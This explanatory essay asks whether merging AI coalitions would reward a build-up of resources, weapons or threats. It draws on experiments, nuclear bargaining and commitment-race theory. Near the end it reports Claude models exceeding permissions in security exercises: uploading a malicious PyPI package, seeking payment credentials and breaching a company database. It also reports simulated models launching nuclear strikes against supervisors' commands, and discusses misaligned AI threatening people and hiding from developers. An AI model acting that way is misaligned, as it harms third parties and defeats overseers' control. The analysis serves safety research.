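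Those who fought also spent more than predicted. In nearly equal pairs, the two players together spent between 306 and 318 points on a fight, compared with a predicted 271. In unequal pairs they spent between 228 and 282, compared with a predicted 190. This spending came after bargaining had failed, so it doesn't directly show how much people would spend to improve a deal. But it suggests that a formula that assumes perfect calculation may underestimate what people put into a contest.

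A player's strength may also depend on how much it has to spend at the start. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people to test whether richer contestants pull further ahead. *The Paradox of Power* (2008), by the same three economists, explains that they often don't, because a poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict. The richer side gains ground only if the conflict is decisive enough. A rival could therefore close much of the gap with an aligned side that has more computing hardware by devoting a larger share of its own resources to the build-up. These contests did not end in a negotiated division, so the comparison with a merger covers only the build-up.

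### Deals made before anyone spends

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would honour an unenforced coin flip that could settle a dispute before either side spent anything on it. The 198 participants, all students at a private American university, stayed in the same pairs for 30 periods. In each period, the flip provisionally gave one player an indivisible prize of 100 francs. If both accepted the result, the period ended. If either refused, they competed for the prize, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's combined spending.

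In theory, each player spends 25 francs on the contest and can expect to gain 25 from it, so a self-interested loser should never accept the flip. Many did:

| How the flip came about | Periods without a contest | Losers who accepted the flip | Average spending in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 54% | 58% | 28.6 |
| Both players opted in, free | 41% | 61% | 24.6 |
| Both players opted in, at 5 francs each | 20% | 78% | 18.6 |

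Players who had paid for the flip were the most likely to accept its result. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signalled a willingness to cooperate, and that people who meant to refuse a bad result were less likely to pay. But both players paid in only 26 percent of periods, so charging for the flip led to more contests overall.

When the coin flip cost money, five pairs never used it in the periods the researchers analysed, but still kept their combined spending below 10 francs on average, compared with the predicted 50. This is the only clear case in these experiments of rivals limiting a build-up without any agreement. It probably depended on playing the same person repeatedly. Two coalitions that merge once would have no later round in which to return a favour or punish a betrayal.

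The coin flip gave both players the same chance, whatever they might have spent, so it resembles fixed equal shares more than a split by power. Players also could not spend before the flip. The experiment therefore shows that people sometimes accept a division that ignores strength, even after losing the flip, but it does not show whether they would have refrained from arming beforehand.

Spending in these contests was unusually close to the prediction. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a review of 30 conflict experiments, 28 of which found significantly more spending than theory predicts.

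### A cement cartel and fishing quotas

A cartel that divides its market by capacity gives its members the same incentive as a merger that divides influence by power. Norwegian cement producers ran such a cartel for decades. Each company's domestic sales quota depended on its share of total capacity, so a company could sell more cement at the cartel's high price by building a larger plant. In a 1999 study, Frode Steen and Lars Sørgard found that the companies built more capacity than the home market needed and exported the surplus cement.

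Economists call this semicollusion, because the companies cooperate on sales but compete on capacity. In 1994, Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal showed in a theoretical model that it can leave companies worse off than competing on both. Each company expects high cartel profits, so it invests more to secure a larger share, and the extra investment can cost more than the cartel earns it.

The cement case is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies in one way, because the companies risked their own money over many years under a known rule. It also shows that the build-up can happen without weapons or any plan to fight. But the plants could export cement, so some of the extra investment earned money. The companies were subject to Norwegian law and faced no risk that a larger rival would seize their plants.

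Fishing quotas also resemble a merger in that a single decision can set shares for many years. When regulators limit a fishery's total catch, they often divide it among boats according to each boat's past catch. A crew that expects this has a reason to catch more fish beyond the money from selling them, because a larger catch now may bring a larger quota later.

Fishery regulators in the United States sometimes announce a control date, warning crews that catches after that date may not count when quotas are allocated. The warning is evidence that officials expect crews to fish more to get a larger quota, but it does not show how much extra fishing crews would do without it.

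A better-measured surge in fishing came from crews who expected to lose access to the fish. Grant McDermott and three colleagues reported in 2019 that fishing around the Phoenix Islands, in the Pacific nation of Kiribati, more than doubled after news of a planned marine reserve. The extra fishing offset about the first year and a half of the later ban. The crews were not competing for future shares, because the reserve would give them none. The case shows how quickly people can respond to a deadline, and it would be a closer match for AI coalitions that expected a merger to put some resources off limits.

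### Language models as players

The most direct recent evidence about AI systems comes from a game without bargaining or build-up. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same language model play each other. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, each player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game.

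Each model played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |

Across all four versions, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5 percent of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the version with messages, but all its games ended in war when it knew the number of periods.

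These figures are a poor measure of how warlike the models are, because the prompt gave players a reason to attack. It ranked the outcomes without assigning them numbers: attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. A player who considers only one period does better by attacking, whatever the opponent does. Peace makes sense only if its benefits add up over time, and the prompt did not say whether they did. One GPT-5 player wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is correct for a single period.

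It is also unclear whether the messages themselves reduced the number of wars. Players could see each other's messages only from the following period on, but 51 of the 52 wars in the basic version and 33 of the 34 in the version with messages began in the first period. Almost all of the reduction therefore happened before any player could have read a message. The prospect of communicating or the wording of the prompt may have made the models more cooperative. Chupilkin interprets the result as evidence that messages help players build trust. That may be true of the games that stayed peaceful, but it cannot explain the difference in first-period attacks.

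The game gave players no incentive to build up power before a merger, because they could not acquire resources, improve their chance of winning, or agree on shares. A test of that incentive would have to let models spend part of a budget on power, tell them how power would affect a permanent division, and compare their spending when power counts for more or less in that division. It would also need numerical payoffs, so that researchers could distinguish a model that overspends from one that calculates correctly.

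Simulations that give language models more to do don't end in a division either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which five models played the leaders of rival nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. All five showed significant early escalation, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalating ones, and nuclear strikes were rare.

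Rivera and colleagues also described arms races between the simulated nations, the closest that language models came to a build-up in these studies. But the simulation did not offer nations a larger share of a peaceful settlement for arming. The models may have armed to guard against attack, to prepare for an attack of their own, or because stories about rival nations in their training data often include arms races. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models in a simulation, which Fujimoto and Benz also describe, and found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions. Some models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. These results are relevant to whether such systems would keep an agreement, but not to how much they would spend to get a better one.

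## Whether capable AI systems would merge before any build-up

In Skaperdas's model, the two sides arm first and bargain afterwards. Two very capable AI systems might instead foresee the build-up, work out what shares it would lead to, and merge on those terms without spending anything on arms. This possibility is the main objection to the idea that mergers reward grabbing resources. The arguments for and against it are theoretical, although states have often bargained over nuclear weapons they had not yet built.

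### The dispute on LessWrong

The argument goes back to the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, which appeared in June 2017. The proponent of merging would give a paperclip maximiser half of what a war would destroy. A sceptic objected that if people would switch off a paperclip maximiser that was easy to defeat, but make a deal with one that was hard to defeat, then a paperclip maximiser would invest in defences or weapons until people preferred a deal. The sceptic expected an arms race, which could turn into war.

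The proponent answered that the paperclip maximiser would not need to invest anything. The two systems would merge at once, and their bargain would take account of everything each side could expect to lose in a possible arms race or war. For example, if the paperclip maximiser had a button that could destroy half of what people value, the merged AI would give more weight to paperclips.

That example supports only a weaker claim. The button already exists, so it is actual power that the paperclip maximiser had to acquire somehow. The reply works only if the paperclip maximiser gets the same extra weight for a button it could build but hasn't.

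The proponent also argued that two systems using correct decision theory would merge instantly, because a way of thinking that leads to predictable waste shouldn't be called rational. But both sides in Skaperdas's model calculate perfectly and still waste resources on arms, because they cannot make an enforceable agreement about their spending. Elsewhere in the thread, the proponent said that sufficiently rational agents should be able to commit themselves in advance. That makes the ability to strike binding deals part of the definition of rationality, and whether real AI systems will have that ability is still unknown.

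### What the reply gets right

Suppose two sides would each spend 25 in a race and end up with half of a stake of 100. If they merge beforehand on equal terms, each keeps 50 instead of netting 25. Merging early also benefits unequal sides. If a built-in advantage gives one side an 80 percent chance of winning, each side would spend 16 on the race, so both are 16 better off if they merge at once and divide the stake 80 to 20. The merger weights can reflect power without either side building up more, as long as they reflect the power each side could have reached.

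*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) develops a formal version of this argument for nuclear weapons. It models two states that bargain repeatedly, with no last round, while one can pay to become more powerful. In a middle range of cases, the other immediately offers concessions that match the value of the weapons programme, which the first accepts instead of building. The first state would start building if the concessions stopped, so the other has a reason to keep making them. The two states can share what they save by not building the weapons.

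Suppose two states divide 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. One state gets 20 a year without nuclear weapons and would get 50 with them, starting the year after it builds them at a cost of 100. An offer of 39 a year is just enough to stop it from building. Over the long run, the deal is worth 20 more to that state than building the weapons, and 80 more to its rival. Their combined gain of 100 equals the cost of the weapons, which the deal avoids.

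Spaniel also finds that the state doesn't build, and its rival has no need to buy it off, when the rival could credibly threaten a preventive war or when the weapons cost too much. A side can therefore claim a share for its potential power only if realising that power wouldn't be too expensive and its rival couldn't easily prevent it. A misaligned system that people could switch off tomorrow would have a weak claim, however powerful it might become if left alone.

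So the reply is sound in principle. But for two AI coalitions to skip the build-up, they would have to make contact before spending resources on it, roughly agree on how the race would have gone, trust each other's disclosures, and be able to make a binding deal that early.

### Contact before the spending starts

No current AI system can merge with another, and this ability will probably develop gradually. Coalitions can already buy computing hardware and develop weapons, so there may be a long period in which they can build up but can't merge. One side may also be ready to merge before the other. The aligned side might consist mostly of people and weaker AI systems that can't check the design of a successor. Or the misaligned system might not exist yet, so those who expect it can prepare for it but can't negotiate with it.

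Whether early spending benefits a side depends on what it buys. Suppose that only the aligned side can spend before contact, and it buys 20 units of arms. When the two sides meet, they work out what would happen if they raced from there. The aligned side would buy another 5 units and its rival would buy 25, so they merge on equal shares. They would have done the same if the aligned side had bought nothing early, so its 20 units were wasted. Basing the merger terms on the expected race therefore discourages early stockpiling, provided that the latecomer has the time and resources to catch up.

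The result is different if early spending makes later spending more effective. Suppose each side can spend 10 before contact on a factory that would double the power it gets from every later unit of spending. If only the aligned side has a factory, it would end a race with two thirds of the stake, so an immediate merger gives it 67. The table shows what the aligned side nets from such a merger.

| | Rival has no factory | Rival has a factory |
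|---|---|---|
| Aligned side has no factory | 50 | 33 |
| Aligned side has a factory | 57 | 40 |

The aligned side and its rival each do better with a factory, whatever the other does, so both build one and each nets 40. That is more than the 25 each would net after a full race, but less than the 50 each would have if neither had built a factory.

### Paying for potential power

A deal that gives each side a share based on the power it could acquire rewards building up the potential to acquire power. If the two sides try to fix this by also accounting for the race for potential, they reward whatever would have helped in that race, and so on. In the worst case, this regress leaves them no better off than an ordinary arms race. If each extra unit of capacity takes the same amount of resources to add, and shares are proportional to capacity, the formula for arms under a strict split by power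 applies to capacity, and each side spends 25 on it. Reducing the resources needed per unit doesn't lower this total, because each side adds more capacity.

The proponent could answer that the systems would merge before the race for potential too. This answer applies only once the systems have made contact. In Alexander's story, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI develop in different galaxies. If each expects to meet a rival someday, each has a reason to build as much capacity as possible before then, and they can't negotiate a limit until they know of each other.

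Nuclear politics shows that a state can benefit from the potential to build a weapon. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* points out that a state which threatens to build a bomb, then accepts concessions not to, ends up better off than if its rival had never expected a bomb. According to Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Italy used its civil nuclear programme to press the United States for military assistance, and Japan did the same to regain Okinawa. In 1979, American officials believed that Pakistan wanted nuclear technology partly as a bargaining chip and might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return.

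*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) quotes a 1975 CIA forecast that states would exploit their nuclear "threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities". Volpe considers the forecast prescient and lists six countries that threatened to proliferate over the next four decades. But Volpe says countries don't invest in expensive nuclear projects simply to collect bargaining chips. These cases are therefore good evidence that potential power brings leverage, but weaker evidence that states acquire it for that reason.

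Volpe also finds that as a country gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more credible, but it has more trouble convincing others that it will stop if they meet its demands. Volpe concludes from studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea that a country is in the strongest position when it first becomes able to produce the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark note research suggesting that getting even that far invites sanctions and preventive strikes.

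A merger would remove much of the limit that Volpe describes. A state that promises nuclear restraint in exchange for concessions keeps its engineers and usually some of its equipment, so the other side has to trust the promise. Merging AI coalitions would hand everything to their successor, so there would be no separate promise left to keep. The nuclear cases may therefore understate how much potential two coalitions would want to acquire before merging.

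When negotiating the merger, each side could disregard any potential that its rival acquired just to get a better deal. But it would have to know why the rival had grown, which is hard to tell because a data centre built for bargaining looks much like one built for research.

### Agreeing on how the race would have gone

The two sides can agree to merge even if they disagree about how a race would end. Suppose each side would lose 25 units by racing, and the aligned side expects to win 70 of the 100 units at stake while its rival expects to win 60. These forecasts can't both be right, but after subtracting their losses, the sides expect to net only 45 and 35, so both would prefer to merge and split the stake 55 to 45. In general, some split is better for both sides as long as the sum of their forecasts exceeds the stake by less than their combined losses from racing. Larger losses therefore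 leave more room for disagreement.

For larger disagreements, the proponent on LessWrong suggested that the two systems could commit to accepting the result of a war fought in 1 percent of the universe, or of a simulated one. Both sides would have a reason to prepare for a small real war, and it could be almost as strong as the reason to prepare for a full one, since the whole stake would depend on the result. A simulation wouldn't consume weapons, but the outcome of a race may depend on what each side would have invented, and doing the research may be the only reliable way to find that out.

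Another commenter pointed out that part of a state may want a war if it can keep most of the gains and leave others with most of the losses. Fearon sets this problem aside by treating each state as a single actor. Similarly, a company that supplies a coalition's chips may profit from a build-up that makes the coalition as a whole poorer, and it may have enough influence to prevent an early merger.

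### Trusted disclosure and a binding deal

A side with a secret weapon may have to reveal it to prove that it deserves a larger share, and revealing it may destroy its value. The proponent suggested that the sides agree on a procedure for checking the secret, with the rival committing in advance to give up more if the check succeeds. Others replied that even admitting to a secret reveals information, and that the secret might be a method of cheating on commitments. One of them thought that the rivals would need a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources, which would mean building the merged AI before they could begin to bargain.

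Potential power is probably harder to disclose than actual power, because inspectors can count missiles but not the inventions that a research programme would have made. A side that can't convince its rival that it could build something may have to build it.

The deal must also hold. In Spaniel's model, a state that gives up its weapons programme doesn't need a court to enforce the concessions it receives, because it can start building again if they stop. It loses that protection if it loses the ability to build. According to the abstract of a talk on this work, Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), expecting to lose that ability is one of two main reasons why states acquire nuclear weapons despite the deals on offer. A misaligned AI that expects its developers to retrain it would be in a similar position, since it could not rely on concessions spread over time. An immediate merger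 would solve this problem, but only if the technology for a binding merger already exists.

A side might also delay merging while it grows, as the sceptic on LessWrong feared the weaker side would. If its rival foresees the growth and already offers terms that reflect it, the side gains nothing by stalling and delays the benefits of merging. Stalling makes sense if the rival underestimates the growth, or refuses to offer such terms because it hopes to prevent the growth.

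Volpe describes several governments that used talks to relieve pressure or buy time. After its secret nuclear facilities were exposed, Iran opened negotiations in 2003 to ward off a preventive attack. North Korea returned to seeking concessions after American officials confronted it with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. Both would have preferred to keep working in secret. An AI coalition that proposes a merger might likewise be more interested in the negotiations than in reaching a deal.

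Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future, which may be another reason to make a deal early.

### What AI systems might do before bargaining

Even if no one builds up, the time before a merger may not be peaceful. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how two AI agents might spend that time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, published the model. Among other things, the agents might bargain over the instructions for a successor that they train together, so the model covers a kind of merger.

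Each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails, which can respond to the other agent's program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove the other would give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Bargaining begins once both agents know which program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its fallback policy, which may be to fight.

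Until then, each agent has three kinds of action available:

1. It can commit to limits on its program, for example by handing later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.
2. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Closing a channel may stop the other from trying to influence it with an early demand.
3. It can prepare, which includes thinking about strategy and developing new ways to make and verify commitments.

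Acquiring computing hardware or weapons would count as preparation, although DiGiovanni concentrates on commitments. The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. These assumptions satisfy two of the hardest conditions for instant merging, the ability to make a binding deal and trusted disclosure. The agents can still fight, because DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they correctly predict each other's commitments.

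In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each build a successor that will insist on 60 percent of a resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before learning that these total 120 percent.

*Taboo “equilibrium”*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's follow-up to DiGiovanni's model, explains why an AI might commit without first checking what the other AI has committed to. Suppose that Alice has registered her program on a server that Bob can read. Bob can avoid a clash by reading it before he commits. But Alice knows this, so she has a reason to include a clause that demands more from anyone who reads it first. If Bob instead promises to lower his demands whenever they clash with hers, she also has a reason to demand more. He may therefore prefer to commit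 without looking and accept some risk of conflict.

### A race to commit

The general problem is known as a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. If both throw away their steering wheels at once, they crash.

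Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect them to work, so each wants to commit before the other does. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war over the difference.

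Kokotajlo suggests that even a very capable AI could make such a mistake, because the pressure to commit early may act on it before it has thought the matter through, and because software can bind itself far more easily than a person can. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that there is little time pressure, because an AI can think for as long as it likes before it looks at the other's commitment. It also proposes limited punishments. If both sides insist on 51 percent of a pie, each destroys a little of the other's share and they end up with 47 percent each, which is much better than war. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the claim that AIs could easily avoid the race, but still thought that limited punishments might stop a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster.

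A related proposal aims to make clashes between demands less harmful without changing what each side demands. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that AIs have individual reasons to avoid the worst bargaining failures if they are sufficiently transparent to each other. If the strategies work as intended, they would make war less likely to ruin what the sides are fighting over, but they would not change the reward for building up first.

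### When committing could replace building up

A race for resources wastes whatever the two sides put into it, even if they later merge peacefully. A race to commit can cause almost no loss if the commitments turn out to be compatible, but large losses if they don't. A coalition wins the race to commit if the other side learns what it has committed to before making its own commitment, so a small coalition could beat a much larger one.

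Suppose each side locks in a demand for either 60 or 40 percent of a stake of 100, without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they share the remainder equally. If both demand 60, they fight a war between equals that destroys 40 percent of the stake. In equilibrium, each side demands 60 half the time, so a quarter of the encounters end in war and the average loss is 10. In a race for resources under a strict split by power, they would lose 50. But DiGiovanni's objection to equilibrium applies here, because nothing ensures that the two sides guess each other's odds correctly. If each is confident that the other will settle for 40, both demand 60, so they fight every time and lose 40.

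Commitments replace resources as the main source of influence only when war would be very destructive. An early commitment can decide only where the deal falls within Fearon's range, the set of deals both sides prefer to war. If the aligned side has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side would lose 15 points by fighting, the aligned side's share can fall anywhere from 45 to 75. If each side would lose only 1 point, the range runs from 59 to 61, and a commitment can move the deal by at most 2 points. To get much more than 61, the aligned side would have to raise its chance of winning by building up.

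The two races can also intensify each other. An AI with more computing hardware can study its rival's likely commitments sooner and develop better ways to make its own commitments binding, so a coalition that has given up on winning a war might still want the hardware.

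## What each side could acquire, and whether the aligned side keeps pace

Computing hardware, territory, research, weapons and the means to destroy what a rival values could all raise a side's merger weight. The successor could still use some of these assets, while others only move shares from one side to the other. The two sides' ability to limit a build-up depends partly on whether each can see what the other has acquired and whether the owner can give it up. The entries in this table are judgements, since no coalition has acquired any of these assets for a merger.

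| Asset | Does it enlarge the stake? | Can the rival see it? | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, energy and chip factories | Yes | Mostly | Yes, at a loss |
| Territory on Earth | Hardly | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing |
| Territory in space | Slightly | Launches, but perhaps not what follows | Perhaps not |
| Research | Yes, unless both sides duplicate it | Poorly | No |
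| Weapons | No | Some kinds | Some kinds |
| Means to destroy what the rival values | No, and using them may shrink it | Only if the owner reveals them | Some kinds |

### Useful assets can still be wasteful

In Skaperdas's model, building up useful assets can waste as much as building up weapons. Suppose the stake is 100, the sides split it in proportion to their power, and the successor can still use half of whatever they build. Each side then gets back half of its own spending through its share of the successor. Because it loses only half a unit for every unit it spends, each side spends 50, twice the 25 it would spend on weapons alone. Together they spend 100 and the successor keeps 50 of that, so they lose 50, the same as if they had bought only weapons.

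If a fraction r of the build-up remains useful, each side spends T/(4(1 − r)) and the combined loss stays at T/2. The loss shrinks a little when the division rule follows power less closely. At a power weight of 0.5, it falls from 25 to 20 if half of the build-up remains useful. An asset causes no loss only if it is worth at least what a side spends on it, and in that case the side would acquire it even with no merger in prospect.

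Commercial motives explain why companies buy AI hardware today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, needs it to serve customers and train new models. This spending is therefore no evidence that anyone is preparing for a merger between AI systems.

The hardware could still count in any future merger, regardless of why companies bought it. But an incentive to build up for a merger would show only in purchases beyond what commerce justifies, and nobody could identify those purchases from the accounts of companies that are betting on years of fast growth.

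Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of land and power, although outsiders would find it much harder to tell what runs in them. Their owner can switch them off or sell them, but the chips lose value within a few years. Chip factories may matter more than data centres in a long build-up, because a side that controls production also decides how much hardware its rival can buy.

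### Territory, research and weapons

Claiming territory mostly changes each side's share rather than the total, because land and matter exist whoever claims them. Space is partly an exception, because distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach as the universe expands. Settling space sooner therefore increases the total, though a few years' delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it. Arriving first could affect the division far more than the total if a settled star system is easy to defend. Sending probes early may also be hard to reverse, because no physical object could overtake a probe travelling close to the speed of light. A radio signal could, so the builders could design the probe to obey a recall order, but the rival would have to trust that they had done so.

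Research increases the total at stake, since a successor can use what either parent discovered. But two sides that work in secret will duplicate many discoveries, and neither will know how far the other has got. The AI industry already has a version of this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluation group's attempt to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had extensive access to private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

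They also disagreed about a specific threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two rival coalitions trying to agree on their relative power would face the same question with less access and more reason to mislead each other. They also could not undo a research advance by agreement, because deleting a model does not delete the knowledge of how to make it.

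Weapons add nothing to the stake unless the successor expects to meet hostile outsiders. An owner can dismantle missiles while inspectors watch. Inspectors cannot see a stock of undisclosed software flaws, but the owner can destroy most of its value by publishing the flaws so that everyone can fix them.

### Why the power to harm counts

A weapon can raise its owner's share even if it would not help win a war. The mathematician John Nash's original theory of bargaining took the threat point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails, as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets both sides influence the threat point. Each side first commits to what it will do if bargaining fails, and then the two sides bargain with those threats in place.

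If both sides value the stake linearly, the result is simple. Let d_A and d_M be what the aligned and misaligned sides would be left with if both carried out their threats. Splitting the gains from agreement equally gives the aligned side

(T + d_A − d_M)/2

and its rival the rest. Only the difference between d_A and d_M affects the division. A threat therefore pays whenever carrying it out would hurt the rival more than the side that makes it.

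Suppose the stake is 100 units and each side would get 30 from a war, so they agree to split the stake equally. The misaligned side then acquires a weapon that would destroy 20 of the aligned side's remaining 30 units, and the misaligned side would lose 5 units by using it. The threat point moves from 30 each to 10 for the aligned side and 25 for the misaligned side, and the misaligned side's share rises from 50 to 57.5. It would therefore give up as much as 7.5 units to get the weapon, even though the weapon produces nothing and the misaligned side hopes never to use it.

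The weapon could also harm things outside the stake. If it would kill people, and the aligned side counts that as a loss of 50 units instead of 20, the misaligned side gets 72.5. An aligned side is probably more exposed to such threats than its rival. People live on one planet and need its air, water and food. A paperclip maximiser cares about the eventual number of paperclips and may own few of them when it bargains, so its rival can threaten little except the stake itself. The aligned side might also refuse on principle to make such threats.

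Defences have the opposite effect. If shelters or vaccine stockpiles cut the harm from the first weapon from 20 units to 10, the aligned side's share rises by 5. These defences would also protect people if no merger took place.

This account depends heavily on whether the sides would carry out their threats. Once bargaining has failed, the misaligned side would lose 5 units by using the weapon and gain nothing, so the aligned side might disregard the threat. Nash's model rules this out by assuming that both sides are bound by their first-stage choices. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gets a similar solution for two parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and finds enforcement much less of a problem there. A merger ends the dealings between the two sides, so it may be closer to Nash's one-off game.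 Nash's assumption would be more realistic for AI systems that can bind themselves in software. A threat also works only if the other side knows about it, so threats are the one part of a build-up that a side has a clear reason to reveal.

### Whether the aligned side can copy its rival

The aligned side might hope to match whatever its rival does. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states this hope more precisely as the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want.

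Christiano needed the assumption for an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry the groups should together end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Christiano offered the assumption as a starting point for reasoning, and much of his post discusses ways it could fail.

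Most obviously, the aligned side could fall behind if people do not manage to build aligned AI as capable as the unaligned kind. They would then have no way to copy their rival's thinking. Humans are also fragile, so an unaligned AI can threaten to kill them, and they may have no equivalent threat to make in return.

People also want many things besides influence over the distant future. If they control 99 percent of resources but devote only a tenth of them to long-run influence, while an unaligned AI devotes all of its 1 percent, Skaperdas's formula gives the AI about 9 percent of that influence instead of 1. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic argument intact. Wei Dai, who had proposed the early version of AI merging, replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano also worried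 that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai's deeper objection is that a corrigible AI, which respects its users' wishes and lets them correct it, will also respect their mistakes. It will therefore do worse than an AI that works out users' real goals and pursues them with its full ability. For example, users might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the user's wish could be broad, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would then use everything that unaligned AIs know to judge which resources are useful, even if the user could not follow its reasoning.

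This answer may keep the aligned side competitive, but people would have to approve acquisitions whose purpose they don't understand. The aligned side can rely less on strategy-stealing the more it insists on informed consent.

Even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, the aligned side can keep its share only by copying its rival's build-up and spending as much, so the race continues.

### Handicaps and advantages

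A coalition that includes governments and voters has to spend time persuading them before it turns farmland into data centres or puts weapons in orbit, and they may refuse. Planning rules, weapons treaties and other laws limit it further. The aligned side also has to check that its own AI systems are still aligned, which takes time and computing power. A misaligned side might ignore consent and obey the law only when somebody is watching.

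It would still face the third problem, though. A paperclip maximiser that builds a more capable successor must ensure that the successor has the same goal, and if people don't know how to guarantee that, the maximiser may not be able to either. A misaligned system that has to hide from its developers would also struggle to test its successors, buy equipment or recruit help.

One advantage for the aligned side is that people and their institutions own nearly all the world's land, power stations, chip factories and money, and courts and police protect that property. An AI system that wants hardware has to persuade, pay, deceive or rob whoever has it. Human allies give the aligned side workers, soldiers and political support. But a misaligned system could also gain legal access and allies by working through a company whose owners think it is aligned, which makes these advantages less secure.

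The aligned side may gain more from restricting its rival than from anything it could acquire itself. Suppose again that the stake is 100 and the sides split it in proportion to their power, but the aligned side can stop its rival from acquiring more than 4 units. The aligned side's best response is to spend 16, which gets it 80 percent of the stake and a net gain of 64, compared with 25 in an unrestricted race. Together, the two sides spend 20 instead of 50.

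AI developers can impose such limits today because the systems run on hardware they control. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude acted outside its permissions. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), the White House also directed AI firms to secure their systems. Developers keep this advantage only as long as they can detect what a system is doing and it cannot operate elsewhere. Restricting a rival also gives it more reason to hide, or to attack before the limits tighten.

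### AI systems that exceed their permissions

Several incidents in 2026 tested those limits. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The task in each exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

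In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the address, so it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

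Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the evidence the model saw and rerunning it from points in the record. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It also withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, since it had relied too much on what the models wrote.

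Mythos 5 also overstepped in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

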